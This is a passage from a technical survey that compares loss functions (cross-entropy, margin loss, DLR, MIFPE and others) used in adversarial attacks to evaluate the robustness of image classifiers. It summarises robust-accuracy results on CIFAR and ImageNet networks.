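On the same network, an attack using the margin loss left 47.78% robust accuracy. The cross-entropy gradient approaches the direction of the margin-loss gradient when the logits are scaled up very far, so both extremes of scale failed on this network, and an intermediate scale did far better.

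### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein remove the scale in another way, by dividing the margin loss by a second difference of logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

A constant added to every logit cancels in both differences, and a positive constant multiplying every logit cancels in the ratio. The loss needs at least three classes. Like the margin loss, it is positive only if the input is misclassified. For a correctly classified input, it lies between −1 and 0.

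For an attack on a target class t, they use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2),

which needs at least four classes. The more complicated denominator prevents a dead end. If the true class were first and the target third, the untargeted denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would be −1 with no gradient.

DLR and the gap-to-gradient ratio both divide a logit gap by something that cancels the scale of the logits, but only the gap-to-gradient ratio is a distance, because it divides by a gradient norm. If the pixel scale changed from 0–1 to 0–255, every distance would be 255 times larger and DLR would stay the same. Making both slopes in the three-class example ten times steeper would reduce the distance to the nearest boundary from 0.5 to 0.05, but DLR at the starting point would still be −0.5.

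The denominator also affects the direction, because the attack differentiates it along with the numerator. Write g₂ for the true class's lead over the runner-up and g₃ for its lead over the third class. For a correctly classified input,

∇DLR = ( −∇g₂ + (g₂/g₃) ∇g₃ ) / g₃.

The first part closes the gap to the runner-up, as the margin loss does. The second part widens the gap to the third class, and it shrinks as the runner-up's logit approaches the top one. Croce and Hein intend this because they want the loss to favour points where the top two logits are close and the third is lower.

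In the three-class example, the third class is the only one the attack can reach. The gradient of DLR at (0, 0) is (0.25, −1), which points mostly away from the boundary at b = 0.5. A step of length 1 along this gradient leads to (0.24, −0.97). This raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.15, but it also raises the distance to the nearest boundary from 0.5 to 1.47. From there, the attack can at best reach a local maximum of −0.13 at (0.68, −0.73), where the classifier is still correct. The targeted version does not have this problem. If we add a fourth class whose logit is always 0 and make class 3 the target, the gradient is (0, 0.96), which points straight towards the boundary.

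PGD gains nothing from DLR's scale invariance, because rescaling the logits changes the length of the margin-loss gradient but not its direction. Croce and Hein note that an extreme scale could in principle still mask the margin loss's gradient, but this would require numbers near the limits of the format. In ordinary cases, a PGD step on DLR differs from one on the margin loss only because of the third logit. That logit can strengthen the attack as well as weaken it. On the Jin and Rinard network, DLR left 21.33% robust accuracy, less than half the figure for the margin loss.

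### The Neural Level Sets network

The most extreme documented case of large logits is a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019). The paper's method samples points on a network's level sets, such as the decision boundary, and relates their positions to the network's parameters, so that training can move the boundary directly. The boundary's position doesn't limit the scale of the logits, which may be why this network's logits became so large. Yu and Xu found leads in the thousands, up to about 25,000. Most are far above the thresholds for both single and double precision.

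The CIFAR-10 version is a ResNet-18 with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 iterations with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and changed only the loss.

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Margin loss | 40.07% |
| MIFPE | 40.06% |

The lowest figure they knew of was 39.77%, from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations. MIFPE and the margin loss differ by one image out of 10,000, and in later runs by Yu and colleagues, which used a slightly different step-size schedule, the margin loss did better by 0.08 percentage points.

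Croce and Hein attacked the same network with seven variants of PGD, including APGD, each with five restarts. With cross-entropy, all seven left the network's accuracy at exactly 78.94%. The variants used different step sizes, which normally give at least slightly different results, so the identical figures suggest that there was no gradient to follow on the images the network still classified correctly. With the margin loss, every variant reduced accuracy to between 40% and 42.3%.

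They then confirmed the cause by dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits made the result much more accurate, with the same loss and attack.

Scale cannot explain why DLR does worse than the margin loss here. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD on DLR left between 44.5% and 57.5% robust accuracy, depending on the step size, and the smallest steps did worst. The pull away from the third class may be the reason. Their targeted version of DLR, which tries nine classes in turn, lowered robust accuracy to 41.16%.

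Even a very simple attack is informative when the logits are well scaled. Yu and Xu report that one step of the fast gradient sign method left 79.83% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 49.76% with MIFPE. (The caption names the TRADES network, but the figures match the Neural Level Sets one.) Replacing the losses inside AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy it measured from 40.22% to 39.89%.

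According to Croce and Hein, Atzmon and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 43.17% for their network, only three points above AutoAttack's figure, so they had not been misled. The danger is that someone else will run a standard cross-entropy attack on such a network and believe the 79%.

Their network for handwritten digits shows that correcting the scale is not always enough. Robust accuracy was 99.28% with cross-entropy, 94.68% with the margin loss and 94.67% with MIFPE. Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, lowered it to 90.86%.

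Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a similar limit when attacking a defence that classifies an image by the nearest of several fixed class centres. The highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant only lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance to each wrong class's centre, without a softmax, lowered it to below 0.5%. The margin loss would probably have worked as well. When Croce and Hein attacked a network trained with the same method, every version of PGD left robust accuracy at about 86% with cross-entropy and below 2% with the margin loss.

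### When the attack keeps the gradient's length

Everything so far applies when PGD normalises the gradient or takes its sign. An attack that does neither is far more sensitive to the scale of the logits. In the three-class example with the logits multiplied by 10, cross-entropy and the margin loss have almost the same gradient direction at (0, 0), so normalised steps would take both attacks to almost the same place. But the raw gradient has length 5 for the margin loss and 0.0002 for cross-entropy, so with the same step size the margin-loss attack moves about 22,000 times as far as the cross-entropy attack.

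Hu and colleagues proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples and tested it with PGD. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues usually see a difference of a few percentage points at most, so they inspected the code. They found that the ℓ∞ attack neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it, so the size of each step depended on the length of the gradient. They report that the cross-entropy gradient often has length 10^−5 or less when a classifier is confident and can approach length 1 when the top two classes are almost tied, while the length of the margin-loss gradient tends to stay within a factor of ten. The apparent advantage of the margin loss was therefore mostly due to a difference in step length.

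In attacks that add the margin loss to the size of the perturbation, multiplying the logits by c has the same effect as giving the loss c times as much weight. Carlini and Wagner's attack compensates by searching for a suitable weight, but values of the confidence κ are still not comparable across networks.

The missing normalisation affected Hu and colleagues' defence as well as their attack. The defence treats an input as suspicious if gradient descent needs too many steps to change its label, using the number of steps as a proxy for distance to the decision boundary. With raw cross-entropy gradients, the steps are tiny when the classifier is confident, even if the boundary is close, so the number of steps depends on confidence as well as distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with sign steps, which all have the same ℓ∞ length.

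## Choosing which wrong class to move towards

An untargeted attack may cross the boundary with any wrong class, but each step can go in only one direction. With the margin loss, the attack moves towards the highest-scoring wrong class, while with cross-entropy it combines the directions towards all wrong classes. Either can be a bad choice. In the three-class example (z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a, z3 = 1 + 4b), the margin loss moves the input towards class 2, which is out of reach with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

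Researchers have tried running a separate attack on each wrong class, designing losses that weight the classes differently, and switching losses partway through an attack.

### One run for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues avoid the choice altogether. Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD once for each wrong class t, each time maximising

z_t − z_y,

and it succeeds if any of the runs does. In the three-class example, the run for class 2 ends at (1, 0) and fails. The run for class 3 ends at (0, 1), where z3 is 5, wherever it starts.

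Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the highest possible margin loss if the logits are linear within the budget. Each run maximizes the difference z_t − z_y for one target class t. This difference is also linear, so it has no local maximum lower than its global maximum within the budget, and the run reaches its highest value. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so its maximum is the best result of the K − 1 runs.

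Adversarially trained networks can be nearly linear within a small perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on four such networks trained on CIFAR-10, allowing both attacks the same number of gradient computations. They tuned ordinary PGD for each network and kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, but MultiTargeted was still stronger on all four. In a longer test on the network of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for 180 restarts of ordinary PGD. On a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. Adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, as we would expect if very few starting points lead to the wrong class that is within reach.

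On a network for handwritten digits, ordinary PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted, with 88.21% against 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to curvature and give some evidence. They collected the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around test images and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear there but the digit network was not. On a smaller, more nearly linear digit network, MultiTargeted did better. When a single difference z_t − z_y has many local maxima, it makes sense to use the runs for more starting points rather than more target classes.

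The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

The drawback is the number of runs, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues reduce it by targeting only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks they tried. But the nearest class may not be among those T. With T = 1, the attack would fail again on the three-class example, because its only target would be class 2.

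AutoAttack includes a similar attack, which runs APGD on the targeted version of DLR once for each of nine target classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, timed it on a CIFAR-10 network. The targeted attack took 1,938 seconds and reduced robust accuracy to 67.29%, while untargeted APGD on DLR took 276 seconds and reduced it to 68.23%. The nine runs took only about seven times as long as one, probably because later runs can skip images that the network already misclassifies after earlier runs.

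### The minimal difference loss

In the runs above, class t only has to score higher than the true class. If the attacker wants the network to output t, then t has to score higher than every other class, and the attacker must also choose which of the top-scoring classes to lower first. The targeted margin loss compares t only with whichever other class currently scores highest.

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) show in *Constrained Gradient Descent* how a targeted attack can fail. In one attack on a CIFAR-10 image, two classes other than the target alternated as the highest-scoring class. Each time the attack lowered one's score, the other's rose, and the target's score never exceeded both. To see how common such switching was, they attacked 512 images on each of two networks at several budgets. For 226 images on one network and 265 on the other, there was a budget at which the prediction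 switched to the same class at least ten times.

Their minimal difference loss, which the attacker minimises, adds up the leads of all the classes ahead of the target:

Σ_i max(0, z_i + δ − z_t),

where δ is a tiny constant (10^−15) that makes ties count. The downhill direction is the sum of ∇z_t − ∇z_i over every class i that is still ahead. All of these classes have equal weight, however large their leads, and a class drops out of the sum once the target has overtaken it. With class 3 as the target in the three-class example, classes 1 and 2 are both ahead at the start, so the direction is (0, 4) + (−0.5, 4) = (−0.5, 8). Once b is about 0.25, class 3 has passed class 2 and the direction becomes (0, 4), straight towards the remaining boundary.

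Lin and colleagues tested the loss in APGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 20 random starts. It found 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. It also took no longer. On one network, a batch of 512 images took 26.8 seconds, compared with 26.9 for the margin loss. Per 10,000 attempts on that network, it found 363 examples that the margin loss missed and missed 86 that the margin loss found.

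These results are for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the true one, so requiring one chosen class to outscore all the others would be stricter than necessary. Lin and colleagues' untargeted attack uses a form of the margin loss instead.

### The probability margin loss

A single run can also take account of several classes if the loss weights them well. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* proposes the probability margin loss,

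PM = p_r − p_y,

where r is the highest-scoring wrong class. Unlike the ordinary margin loss, it has a gradient that involves every class. The paper writes this gradient as a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers p_y and one that raises p_r. Collecting the terms by direction gives

∇PM = p_r (∇z_r − ∇z_y) + (p_y − p_r) ∇CE.

The first term points towards the top rival, like the gradient of the margin loss. The second term is the cross-entropy mixture, weighted by how much more probable the true class is than the top rival. As the attack approaches the boundary, this difference shrinks to zero, leaving only the direction towards the top rival.

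In the three-class example, the gradient at (0, 0) is about (0.174, 0.151). It points 49 degrees away from b, the direction of the nearest boundary, compared with 19 degrees for cross-entropy and 90 for the margin loss. A step of length 1 ends at (0.75, 0.66), where z3 is 3.63, so the attack succeeds.

The paper tested the loss on 29 of the most robust published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With 100 steps of PGD, the loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every network. The improvement over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points and averaged 1.22 on ImageNet. The paper links the larger gains to the number of classes, although the ImageNet tests also used different architectures and a smaller budget.

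In the same paper, however, PGD attacks using MIFPE, Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, left lower robust accuracy than those using the probability margin loss on 28 of the 29 networks. So did attacks that switched from one loss to another partway through. Like the probability margin loss, MIFPE moves from a mixture of classes towards the top rival as the correct class's lead shrinks, so that idea may be sound even if the probability margin loss is not the best version of it.

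The paper's complete attack is stronger because it adds a first stage, which maximises either p_r or −p_y alone for the first 25 of 100 steps before switching to the full loss. In the published algorithm, a single run starts with −p_y, whose gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy. The complete attack left the lowest robust accuracy of all the individual attacks tested, though by at most about 0.2 points. On one ImageNet network, it took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack.

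Even so, a separate run for each class found adversarial examples that this attack missed. Adding APGD on targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. The combination reduced robust accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks and took about a quarter of the time.

### The stages of SDM

Liu and colleagues designed sequential difference maximization (SDM) to avoid the inputs they had found with high cross-entropy but a correct prediction. It maximises the same difference, p_r − p_y, but in stages, each starting from the point where the last one ended. The first stage maximises −p_y. Each later stage n uses a loss called the directional probability difference ratio. While the input is still correctly classified, this loss reduces to

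(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n) + ζ),

where p_(n) is the nth-largest probability and ζ is 10^−10.

In stage 2, the second-largest probability is p_r, so the denominator is the constant ζ. For sign steps, this stage is therefore the same as an attack on the probability margin loss. In stage 3, the denominator is the top rival's lead over the third class. The loss is negative at this point, so the attack can raise it either by narrowing the gap to the true class or by lowering the third class's probability. Later stages do the same with the fourth and fifth classes. After the input crosses the boundary, the denominator changes form so that lowering these classes' probabilities still raises the loss.

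Pushing down the third class can be a mistake, as it is with DLR. At the start of the three-class example, SDM's stage 3 gradient is about (2.9, −6.3), which points away from the only boundary within reach. SDM avoids this problem because its first stage follows the cross-entropy direction and raises class 3 before any later stage can push it down.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training and three newer variants. SDM and the CW attack ran for 500 steps, and APGD ran for ten restarts of 50 steps each.

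| Defence | APGD | CW attack | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 57.28% | 56.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 49.37% | 53.70% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 47.66% | 50.63% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.96% | 49.28% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

SDM beats APGD by an average of 4.2 percentage points here, and by similar amounts on CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. However, APGD's results stay within a point of those for PGD on cross-entropy, which suggests that APGD used cross-entropy too. On the three newer defences, the CW attack alone gains 3.0 to 4.3 points over APGD, so much of SDM's advantage there comes from comparing the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, as the CW attack already did. SDM gains 0.7 to 2.3 points over the better of APGD and the CW attack.

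AutoAttack was stronger than SDM on three of these four networks, and on six of eight when Liu and colleagues included CIFAR-100, but never by more than 0.7 points. SDM is much faster. On one ImageNet network, it reached a success rate of 70.31% in 3 hours, while AutoAttack took 112 hours to reach 70.52%. SDM's advantage over APGD depends on the perturbation budget. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, APGD was slightly ahead at budgets of 16/255 and above, where both attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images.

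It is less clear whether SDM needs all its stages. With ten steps, five stages of two steps beat two stages of five steps by 1.8 to 5.2 points. But the two-stage version also used −p_y for half of its steps, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of stages. With 50 steps, the results for five, six and ten stages per cycle were within 0.1 points of each other.

### Changing the loss during the attack

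The alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues divides the steps equally between two or three existing losses and starts each stage where the last one ended. It beat cross-entropy and the margin loss when each was used alone. Antoniou and colleagues also compared switching between these two losses with other ways of using the same 100 steps. The table shows their results, averaged over 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

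| Use of the 100 steps | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin loss only | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of the two (better of two weightings) | 56.87% |
| Margin loss, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Two separate runs of 50 steps | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin loss | 55.80% |

A weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin loss hardly improves on the margin loss alone. Its weights stay fixed, so cross-entropy keeps pulling the attack towards other classes even when it is close to one boundary. Two separate runs, one with each loss, get most of the benefit of switching, so much of the gain comes from trying both. Starting the second stage where the first ended adds another 0.28 points, but only if cross-entropy comes first.

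An earlier attack switches between parts of a single loss. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, observe that the margin loss has two terms, z_r and −z_y, and that one term's gradient can be so much larger than the other's that it almost entirely determines the attack's direction. Their margin decomposition attack therefore maximises one term in the first stage and the whole loss in the second. The next restart begins with the other term. They found imbalanced gradients in 6 of 17 defences, and their attack lowered measured robustness about 2% further than the best single attack did.

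Antoniou and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from switching losses rather than from correcting the imbalance. Every loss in their attack combines several logits, so the imbalance could affect each of them. Yet their three-loss version lowered robust accuracy further than margin decomposition did on 13 of 15 networks with the same schedule of step sizes. An attack can therefore do well without separating the terms, though separating them may still help on the defences where Ma and colleagues found an imbalance.

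*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses up to eight losses at once. It optimises a set of adversarial examples together, so no single example has to score well on every loss. The method also identifies losses that work well in combination, which led to a smaller version with three losses.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity propose a much simpler hybrid, which runs APGD on DLR but uses cross-entropy during initialisation, when APGD computes its first gradient. On a CIFAR-100 network, the hybrid reduced robust accuracy to 39.00% in 215 seconds. Untargeted APGD on DLR reduced it to 39.59% in the same time, and targeted APGD reduced it to 38.81% in 1,241 seconds. Across 12 networks, the hybrid always beat untargeted APGD on DLR, by 0.18 to 1.10 percentage points, and fell short of the targeted attack by 0.05 to 1.09 points.

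Cross-entropy supplies only one gradient, but it affects the search beyond that step. APGD's first step is twice the budget, so under an ℓ∞ limit it moves every pixel to the edge of its permitted range. The sign of the cross-entropy gradient determines which edge, and the search continues from there using DLR.

A second version improves on this by a further 0.03 to 0.41 points. Before switching to ordinary DLR, it takes a few steps that maximise the negative of targeted DLR, with the tenth most probable class as the target:

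(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the input away from class t. However, for a correctly classified input, the denominator also makes the gradient of the ratio lower the true class's logit and raise those of the third and fourth classes. The steps therefore move the input towards two classes that the margin loss ignores and that ordinary DLR may push it away from, which could explain the improvement. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test other choices of target.

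### Why the order matters

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also reversed their hybrid, using DLR for the initialisation and cross-entropy for the rest. On the CIFAR-100 network, this left 43.01% robust accuracy, four points more than the original order. They conclude that cross-entropy is better for starting an attack and DLR for finishing it, but the four-point difference mainly reflects which loss was used for most of the steps. The reversed attack uses cross-entropy for almost all of its steps, and APGD with cross-entropy alone left 44.06%. Starting with DLR improved the cross-entropy attack on all eight networks where they tried it, by 0.33 to 1.05 points, about as much as starting with cross-entropy improved the DLR attack.

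Antoniou and colleagues' experiment tests order better because each loss gets 50 steps in either order. Starting with cross-entropy was better on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.21 to 0.94 points. On every network, the reversed order still beat both single losses but was slightly worse than two separate runs, so after 50 steps on the margin loss, it would have been better to run cross-entropy from the original image.

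Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss probably helps because the cross-entropy steps find a class within reach and the margin-loss steps then cross its boundary. This would also explain why that order works better. In the three-class example, one small step on cross-entropy can raise class 3 above class 2, after which the margin loss leads straight towards the right boundary. In the reverse order, the margin-loss steps first move towards class 2, and the cross-entropy steps then have to reverse that movement. This explanation remains a conjecture for trained networks. To test it directly, one could record the top rival class at the start, at the switch and at the end, and check whether the extra successes come from images whose top rival changed during the first stage.

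Antoniou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that switching losses widens the search. On three networks, they measured the distance between an attack's successive points. With a single loss, the steps shortened as the attack settled, but they suddenly lengthened when the attack switched losses. This supports the claim that a switch gets the search moving again, but they plotted only attacks that began with cross-entropy, so the measurements cannot show why starting with cross-entropy is better.

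Liu and colleagues say that lowering p_y first narrows the space that later stages have to search, but they do not compare SDM with a version that reorders the stages. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say that cross-entropy provides strong initial gradients, but that argument applies only to targeted attacks.

The hybrid may also benefit from a side effect of how APGD tracks the loss. APGD records a loss value as well as a gradient at initialisation, and later compares new values with the best so far. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is never positive for a correctly classified input. If the hybrid keeps the initial cross-entropy value, no correctly classified point can count as an improvement, so APGD would shorten its steps and return to the starting point more often. Recomputing the starting value with DLR before the main loop would show how much of the hybrid's gain comes from this effect.

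## Success rates at a fixed budget

A fair comparison of two losses uses one attack and changes only the loss, keeping the model, test images, budget, step rule, starting points, and number of iterations and restarts the same. Published comparisons often don't do this. *AttackBench* (2024) reports that each new attack beats its predecessors under a different setup and with a different number of passes through the network, and proposes giving every attack the same maximum number of passes. This is easy when comparing losses, because computing the loss from the logits takes almost no time compared with a pass through the network.

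Comparisons between losses can mislead when the attacks make different numbers of runs. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 44.75% robust accuracy after one run with cross-entropy and 44.28% after nine runs with targeted DLR, so the difference doesn't show that DLR is the stronger loss. Untargeted DLR was weaker than cross-entropy even with five restarts, leaving 46.03%.

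The choice of test images also affects measured success rates. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between losses. Comparing two losses on the same images removes most of this noise, because only the images where one loss succeeds and the other fails affect the difference.

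An attack should also count an image as broken if the model misclassified any point the attack tried. The point with the highest cross-entropy can be correctly classified, so an attack that keeps only that point may discard an adversarial example it had already found.

Even a fair test gives an answer for one step rule only. On one of two networks by Wang and Zhang, PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget left 59.93% robust accuracy with the margin loss and 61.40% with DLR. With steps of twice the budget, the figures were 52.56% and 38.23%. The order reversed, and DLR went from slightly worse to 14 points better. Such sensitivity is a sign of trouble with the gradients. On the TRADES network, Yu and Xu added momentum and a shrinking step size to plain PGD. This lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points for each of four losses and left their order unchanged. (The caption names the Neural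 Level Sets network, but the figures match TRADES.)

### The 2020 baseline

Croce and Hein ran the first large test of this kind, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of ordinary PGD that most often performed best.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
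| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR gained 4 to 5 points, and replacing PGD with APGD gained 1 to 2. Croce and Hein also compared the losses by their best results on each model across all the step rules they tried. By that measure, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger, so they judged DLR more stable.

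Three models with badly masked gradients, including the Neural Level Sets network, account for about three quarters of the margin loss's average lead over cross-entropy under APGD. Excluding them reduces the lead from 4.5 points to about 1.2 on the remaining 40 models. Cross-entropy was stronger on at least eight of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, including the network from Mądry and colleagues.

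DLR's lead over the margin loss is even more concentrated, coming entirely from five models on which DLR was 3 to 27 points stronger under APGD. On the other 38, the margin loss was ahead by an average of about 0.6 points. Untargeted DLR didn't work well on the five models either, since AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracy by another 10 to 14 points. PGD did best on them with its largest steps, and Croce and Hein suspect that such steps act as an informed random search where the gradient is unreliable. It would be fairer to say that DLR fails less badly on these five defences than to call it the better loss.

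On six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the best and worst of the three losses differed by at most 0.8 points. APGD came within about 3 points of AutoAttack with each loss, so none of these models seems to have badly masked gradients, which were the largest source of differences in the ℓ∞ tests.

### Both orders in one table

Yu and Xu added their own loss, MIFPE, to the comparison in 2023. They ran PGD for 100 iterations with the same momentum and shrinking step sizes for every loss. The table shows robust accuracy for six of their CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy they knew of, from an ensemble with at least 4,900 iterations.

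| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Misclassification-aware training (MART) | 61.60% | 58.03% | 58.73% | 56.88% | 56.29% |
| Proper definition | 64.66% | 61.55% | 61.62% | 61.12% | 61.04% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.19% | 44.83% |
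| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

In the first three rows, the margin loss and DLR beat cross-entropy by about 3 to 6 points. In the last three, cross-entropy wins by up to 1.5 points. Those last three networks are the only ones of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test on which cross-entropy beat the margin loss. The margin loss led by 39 points on the Neural Level Sets network and by 0.8 to 6.1 points on the other 15.

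The training method may explain part of the pattern. The three networks on which cross-entropy does better come from ordinary adversarial training or faster versions of it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that PGD on cross-entropy and the CW attack had nearly equal success rates on ordinarily trained networks, while the CW attack led by several points after MART and two other newer defences. Perhaps those defences spread probability over more of the wrong classes, which would pull the cross-entropy gradient in more directions. But one network in Yu and Xu's table is an exception. It came from ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, and the margin loss led on it by 1.6 points.

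The margin loss is the safer choice for an evaluator who doesn't know in advance what kind of network they will be testing. On these 19 networks, it overstated robust accuracy by at most 2.8 points relative to the lowest known figure, while cross-entropy overstated it by up to 7.7 points even with the Neural Level Sets network excluded.

DLR does worse in Yu and Xu's results than in the 2020 data. The margin loss beats it in 39 of the 40 rows of their full table, which covers four datasets and two norms. This agrees with the 2020 data once the five unusual models are excluded from the average.

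MIFPE was the strongest of the four losses in all 40 rows. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.9 points more than the best of the other three.

### Current robust models

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* gives the clearest recent comparison. It covers 29 networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the paper's results for 100 steps of PGD, averaged within each dataset. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

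| Loss | CIFAR-10 (10 networks) | CIFAR-100 (8) | ImageNet (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.5% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| DLR | 68.6% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Margin loss | 68.6% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| MIFPE | 67.7% | 37.1% | 54.2% |
| AutoAttack, for reference | 67.4% | 36.8% | 53.5% |

(One margin-loss figure for CIFAR-10 looks like a misprint. Correcting it would lower that average by about 0.1.)

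On the CIFAR datasets, cross-entropy still overstates robust accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, the margin loss by a little over 1, and MIFPE by about 0.3. Cross-entropy was the weakest of the four losses on all 18 networks. The margin loss and DLR now give almost the same results there.

On ImageNet, one network, labeled "Mixing" in the paper, again distorts the averages. Its robust accuracy under attack was 67.55% with cross-entropy, 61.05% with DLR and 59.79% with the margin loss. Without it, the margin loss's average lead over cross-entropy drops from 1.0 to 0.4 points, and DLR falls slightly behind cross-entropy. Mixing is also the only one of the 29 networks on which MIFPE did worse than the margin loss (by 2.7 points). On the other ten ImageNet networks, MIFPE did better than the margin loss by an average of 1.8 points.

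A newer ImageNet test seems to contradict this. In 2026, Liu and colleagues attacked six networks with a budget of 8/255, and PGD on cross-entropy beat the CW attack on five of them, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. However, their CW attack differs from PGD in more than the loss. It minimises the perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner's does, and adds a limit on its size. Their ℓ2 results suggest that this difference matters a lot. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the CW attack stalled at a success rate of 94.74%, while PGD reached 99.99%. Croce and Hein found that changing only the loss made almost no difference under ℓ2, so the optimiser is the more likely explanation, and the ImageNet result is weak evidence about the losses.

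### Different losses break different inputs

Two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different inputs. When Liu and colleagues ran PGD and the CW attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-34, the success rates differed by only 0.27 points, but on 3.41% of the images one attack succeeded and the other failed.

If the test covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, PGD broke 184 images that the CW attack didn't, and the CW attack broke 157 that PGD didn't. If the two attacks were equally strong, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in seven. The test therefore can't establish which attack is stronger, but it does show that running both breaks more images than running either one.

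With a different step rule, by contrast, APGD broke nearly every image that PGD did. APGD broke another 0.73% of the images that PGD had missed, while PGD broke fewer than 0.03% that APGD had missed. Running the old optimiser alongside a better one for the same loss therefore adds little. Adding an attack with a different objective breaks more images.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the same effect on newer defences. It counts an image as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, mainly 100-step PGD and a 30-step CW attack. The results below are for three CIFAR-10 networks with FTA2C, a 2026 defence.

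| Network | PGD | CW attack | All attacks combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.07% | 52.22% | 49.73% | 48.10% |
| Second | 52.15% | 52.36% | 50.95% | 50.17% |
| Third | 52.29% | 51.18% | 50.57% | 49.18% |

The combination is 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than the better single attack. The first two columns are a poor comparison of the losses because the attacks used different numbers of steps, but each attack still finds examples the other misses.

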